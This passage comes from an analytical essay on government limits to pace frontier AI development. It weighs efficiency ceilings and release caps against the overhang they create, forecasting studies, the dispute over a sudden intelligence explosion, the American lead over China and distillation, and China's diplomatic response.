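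Suppose physical compute grows by a factor of c a year, known efficiency by a, and permitted efficiency by p. After t years, the ceiling has caused a delay of

D = t × ln(a / p) / ln(c × a)

If compute grows fourfold a year, each year under the ceiling gains about 3.3 months, so two years gain 6.7 months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises about 8 points in 6.7 months, which is roughly the gap Epoch AI reports between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

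The overhang is (a / p)^t, so the fourfold overhang and the 6.7-month delay are the same quantity in different units. Once developers use up the overhang, the only delay left is the months they need to train a new model. A lasting delay requires the ceiling to slow discovery as well. Companies might search less hard for methods they cannot use. If known efficiency therefore grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, about 1.8 of the 6.7 months would remain after the ceiling ended.

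A shrinking compute allowance leaves companies with chips they can't use for training. If effective compute grew at the target rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would be 2.5 times its starting value after two years, compared with 144 times without a limit, a delay of about 20 months. But if companies kept buying chips at the old rate, they could then increase effective compute 57-fold by returning the unused chips to training.

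A release cap creates an overhang of finished but unreleased models. If a company releases its newest model each time the cap allows, this overhang never exceeds the progress made in one interval, or about 6.5 points for a 24-week interval, while the overhang under the efficiency ceiling doubles every year. But a release cap causes almost no delay inside the company, and the company can release a finished model on the day the cap ends.

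### Shifting the curve or stretching it

Calero argues that a slowdown should give people more time in what he calls the critical window, the range of capability just before models become seriously dangerous, where preparation achieves the most. Models in that range are similar enough to the dangerous ones that experiments on them are informative, and they can do some of the safety work. Amodei's view that pacing makes more sense now than in 2023 rests on the same idea.

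A short limit that ends before the window delays when developers reach it, but they then pass through it as fast as they would have without the limit, or faster if they are still using up an overhang. A limit that covers the window makes developers spend longer inside it.

Suppose the window begins when effective compute reaches 100 times today's level and ends at 1,000 times. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year without a ceiling and sixfold with one, and that developers can apply stored methods immediately.

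| When the ceiling applies | Window begins | Window ends | Time in the window | Overhang when the window ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 1.9 | Year 2.8 | 11 months | None |
| From today until the window begins | Year 2.6 | Year 2.8 | 2.5 months | None |
| From today until the window ends | Year 2.6 | Year 3.9 | 15 months | 14-fold |
| Only during the window | Year 1.9 | Year 3.1 | 15 months | 2.4-fold |

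If the government lifts the ceiling just as the window opens, developers apply a sixfold overhang and skip most of the window. Safety researchers then get 2.5 months there, compared with 11 if there had been no ceiling. Applying the ceiling only during the window gives them as much time as starting it today, and leaves a much smaller overhang at the end.

Nobody can time a ceiling that precisely. Calero thinks people may not recognise a critical window even when they are in it, and that different risks have different windows. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. A government that waits for clear evidence could miss an 11-month window, which is a reason to start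 early despite the larger overhang.

Because of this uncertainty, Calero proposes a limit that officials can tighten or loosen. He suggests automatic triggers, or a schedule that applies unless someone overrides it, because central decisions may come too slowly. The most useful level of capability can also rise over time. Once researchers have learned most of what they can from one generation of models, holding capability there achieves little, and they need slightly better models to continue.

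More time in the window can do harm if nobody uses it well, because thieves have longer to steal the weights and other developers have longer to catch up. Calero still accepts that a complete pause might be right, for instance if danger appears suddenly without warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that merely slowing AI development would not leave enough time.

For a release cap, the relevant window is the one the public sees. Suppose it is 10 points wide on Epoch AI's index. A company that releases a model every six weeks would release about six models in that range, while one that releases every 26 weeks would release one or two. The slower schedule gives outsiders more time with each model, but they see fewer intermediate models before dangerous ones. It gives the company's own safety researchers no extra time.

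### Ending a limit

A government can end a ceiling abruptly or raise it gradually. The table continues the example of a two-year ceiling that leaves a fourfold overhang.

| Permitted efficiency growth after year 2 | Growth in effective compute in year 3 | Time until the overhang is gone |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 48-fold | One training run |
| 6-fold a year | 24-fold | 2 years |
| 4-fold a year | 16-fold | 4.8 years |
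| 3-fold a year | 12-fold | Never |

Any relaxation of the ceiling that uses up the overhang makes progress faster for a time than it was before the ceiling. Raising the ceiling gradually spreads out this faster progress, so that developers and evaluators see intermediate models. If the ceiling rises only as fast as new efficiency gains are discovered, progress returns to its normal speed and the 6.7-month delay lasts. However, the fourfold overhang also remains, and someone has to enforce the ceiling indefinitely.

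Calero warns that enforcement becomes harder as the overhang grows. Better methods and cheaper chips let more developers reach the forbidden level, and a developer gains more capability by breaking the rule. Eventually, the government has to loosen the limit or restrict the research and chip production that add to the overhang, at great economic cost.

The overhang may also grow more slowly. Calero notes that if a five-year limit on research compute reduced demand for chips, manufacturers would get less practice and smaller economies of scale, so hardware would improve more slowly. He is unsure how strong this effect would be, since AI companies are already short of compute. Hardware progress would probably not slow in this way under an efficiency ceiling, because companies would want more chips to compensate for the methods they could not use.

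Calero also suggests raising a limit slowly until progress runs into natural barriers, such as the communication delays that could eventually stop training runs from growing. Little would then be left to release. This works for a cap on the size of training runs, but under an efficiency ceiling, stored methods would still be useful after runs had stopped growing.

Ending a release cap is simpler because less has been held back. The main risk is that several companies launch their waiting models in the same week, when evaluators and security teams are trying to assess them all. A law could avoid this by shortening the interval between releases in steps or giving each company a different end date.

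### What the existing models can tell us

One of the two main modelling studies of slower AI development covers slower growth in compute, and the other covers limits on research. Neither models an output cap, but parts of both still apply.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025 by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, examines METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while developers' compute also grew at a steady rate.

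*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute:

ln Y = α + γ × (ln A + ln C)

A is efficiency, C is training compute, and α and γ are constants. Efficiency depends on compute for experiments. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test the equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single value of γ explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model's compute was split between size and data. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because they tested only two families and saw some flattening among the largest models.

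They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because developers make less of the necessary progress before growth slows. If additional compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

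These delays do not apply to an efficiency ceiling. In the study, a shortage of compute slows both training and discovery, but under a ceiling companies can keep buying chips and running experiments. The equation for Y still applies. With the study's estimate of γ, about 0.454, fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency a year make the time horizon double every 7.4 months, close to the observed rate. If a ceiling limits efficiency growth to 1.5-fold a year, the time horizon doubles every 10.2 months. When the ceiling ends after two years, the fourfold overhang would raise the time horizon about 1.9-fold in one step, for example from 20 hours to 38. A release cap changes neither A nor C, so the equation implies no delay in capabilities inside companies.

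Adding a separate estimate of human researchers' contribution changes the model's result only slightly, with halved compute growth reducing time-horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50. AI research labour, which the model also leaves out, could matter much more. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, time horizons will grow faster than the study forecasts.

The other study uses a model that does include this feedback. The model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. For its pacing proposals, the group assumed that the compute-allocation rule would start once companies had automated coding, and ran the model with the median assumptions of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

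Holding research compute to a constant share gains most of its time at fairly low capability levels. Under a rule that researchers must use AI models at least nine months old, progress is faster at low levels and slower at high ones. Starting any limit earlier adds more time before coding is automated but less time afterwards. Whether that is a good trade depends on which of those periods carries more of the risk.

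A ceiling on efficiency gains should resemble the rule on older models in this respect, because the efficiency developers may use would grow at a fixed rate however fast research becomes. If AI researchers raised the growth of known efficiency from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, each year under a 1.5-fold ceiling would gain 6.2 months instead of 3.3. The ceiling would therefore gain the most time during an explosion in AI research, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable. But the overhang would also grow 6.7-fold a year instead of 2-fold, and a government that lost control of the ceiling then would face a very large jump.

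Dates from the AI Futures Model are unstable. The December 2025 version put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model did. Three months later, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, 2026). This baseline shift of about a year and a half is larger than most of the delays calculated here, so the model is more useful for comparing limits than for predicting when a capability will arrive under one of them.

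### The dispute over dry tinder

Forethought criticizes Plan A for the overhang of chips that builds up while an international agreement holds. It compares the chips to dry tinder, which is harmless until lit. By its estimates, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

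Storing forbidden algorithms adds to the danger, because a country that broke the agreement could apply them all at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to start an intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s.

The AI Futures Project proposed mutually assured compute destruction to address this problem. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country's forces could reach the other's data centres. Chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would stop authorising the cheater's chips and destroy its data centres.

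Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation and destroying the chips might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The greater doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works if both sides refrain from attacking, but here the injured country has to attack and expect to lose its own data centres in return. It might also have to destroy chip factories and much of the cheating country's automated industry to stop it from rebuilding. A president unsure whether the danger justified this could hesitate too long.

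One reader replied that the 25-fold and 600-fold figures cannot be right because some research takes time regardless of compute. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. To compress a year of research into a day, researchers would have to avoid nearly every such delay.

Economic theory supports part of this reply. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, criticises growth models that let research go arbitrarily fast if it has enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers will double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test several rounds of improvements.

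AI research has similar limits. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for dividing and coordinating the work. If that technology improves as fast as the inputs grow, an explosion can happen as the usual models predict. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it improves too slowly, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

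A simple formula gives a sense of the difference this could make. Suppose that a share s of a year's research cannot go any faster, and that extra compute speeds up the rest by a factor k. The work then takes

T = s + (1 − s) / k

years. If k is 25 and s is zero, it takes two weeks. If s is 5 percent, it takes nearly five weeks, and if s is 20 percent, about twelve. With s at 20 percent, even a 600-fold speed-up only reduces the time to about ten and a half weeks. Nobody has measured s. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied these limits and suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

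The reply makes an explosion within a day much less plausible, but three months would still be very fast for governments that take longer than that to pass a law. The limits can also loosen. Replacing human researchers with AIs, which can share code and records instantly, could bring a large one-time gain in coordination, and better tools could shorten the slow steps.

The reply also applies mainly to chips. A company that has stockpiled chips still has to do the research, which involves a lot of waiting, but a company under an efficiency ceiling has already found the methods and only needs to train a model with them. The overhang from an efficiency ceiling, though smaller than Plan A's stock of compute, is therefore quicker to use.

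The AI Futures Project considers the efficiency overhang less important for domestic pacing because it expects a national limit to last a fairly short time. If efficiency doubled each year, the overhang would be twofold after one year but about a thousandfold after ten.

### How far ahead American developers are

If American companies slow down and others do not, the time available depends partly on how far ahead the American companies are. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at about 4 to 8 months. Epoch AI found an average gap of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's CAISI (2026) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about 8 months behind the frontier. President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

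People disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that models arrive in steps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The gap therefore depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the next stronger or the next weaker American model. Gaps also vary by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was well below the most recent frontier models in hacking.

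The AI Futures Project estimates that if American development stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the present gap because much of its progress depends on American models and algorithms. Together with the estimate of the present gap, this implies that Chinese developers would progress at between a third and two thirds of their current speed without new American work to learn from.

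Under the 1.5-fold ceiling, American effective compute would grow at 72 percent of its normal speed on a logarithmic scale. If Chinese developers kept their current speed, they would gain 0.28 months on the Americans every month, so a lead of 4 to 8 months would last 14 to 29 months. If they slowed down too, the lead would last longer or might not shrink at all. A complete halt would erase the lead in about a year, even assuming that China depends heavily on American progress.

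American companies could also regain most of the 6.7-month delay from an efficiency ceiling with one training run if China came close to overtaking them and the government lifted the ceiling. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. A release cap uses up even less of the American lead than an efficiency ceiling does.

This reserve of unused methods is valuable only if companies can keep it secret, because Chinese developers who stole the methods would not be bound by the ceiling. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against theft by foreign governments, and argues that racing ahead could give China the most dangerous capabilities almost immediately. It suggests that slowing capability gains while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when the most capable models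 arrive.

### Whether followers slow down too

The essay *America First* argues that pacing the US alone could slow AI progress everywhere. It asks whether Chinese developers could overtake a leader whose models they learn from. Its author calls the argument speculation without much evidence and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's capability comes from public American models.

The case for a strong dependence starts with distillation. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes a statement by Anthropic that Chinese laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that distillation requires no access to a model's weights and saves Chinese developers scarce compute. Once one of them has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

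How much time a cap buys also depends on how companies copy each other's algorithms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with the most compute tend to make the major discoveries, such as reasoning models, and that companies with less compute can replicate them at a fraction of the research cost. Fewer discoveries by the leaders would therefore leave followers with less to copy.

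But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Distilled data gives a developer a good start in teaching a model to reason, but the post does not regard it as the main source of progress. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that other factors matter at least as much. These include legitimate ones, above all the skill of Chinese scientists, as well as hacking and insiders who pass on secrets.

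A release cap delays distillers only by the weeks each model is held back, and it does nothing to stop the theft of methods. An efficiency ceiling makes public American models less capable than they would otherwise be, but followers may still learn the unused methods from papers, departing staff or theft. If the critics of the distillation theory are right, an American cap slows China only a little, and the estimate of 14 to 29 months is closer to the truth than the assumption that the lead never shrinks.

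### China's response

China's government has shown no interest in slowing down on American terms. Amodei's September essay called for pacing AI development while continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

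Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but they did not agree to slow development. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wrote in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that China suspects American safety rhetoric is meant to keep it in second place. He expects little from the incident channel because China finds it hard to share information in a crisis.

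The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, Global Times, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). These agreements concern how countries use AI and handle accidents, so they do little to prepare for a limit on the pace of AI development. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed.

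China also has economic reasons to refuse. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is narrowing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A slowdown now would stop China from using these advantages while it is still behind.

An efficiency ceiling would give China a further reason for suspicion. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, so they depend more on better methods. If both countries accepted the same ceiling, American companies could compensate by buying more chips, while export controls would stop Chinese companies from doing the same. A limit on effective compute would treat gains from chips and gains from methods equally, but it would still preserve the American lead if it let each country grow at the same rate from its current level.

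The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States can gain at most about a year by slowing its own AI development unless China adopts similar rules, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. China might adopt such rules on its own because it also wants AI development to be safe, and both countries would then slow down without a treaty. If it doesn't, an American cap could still give regulators experience they would need to run an international one.
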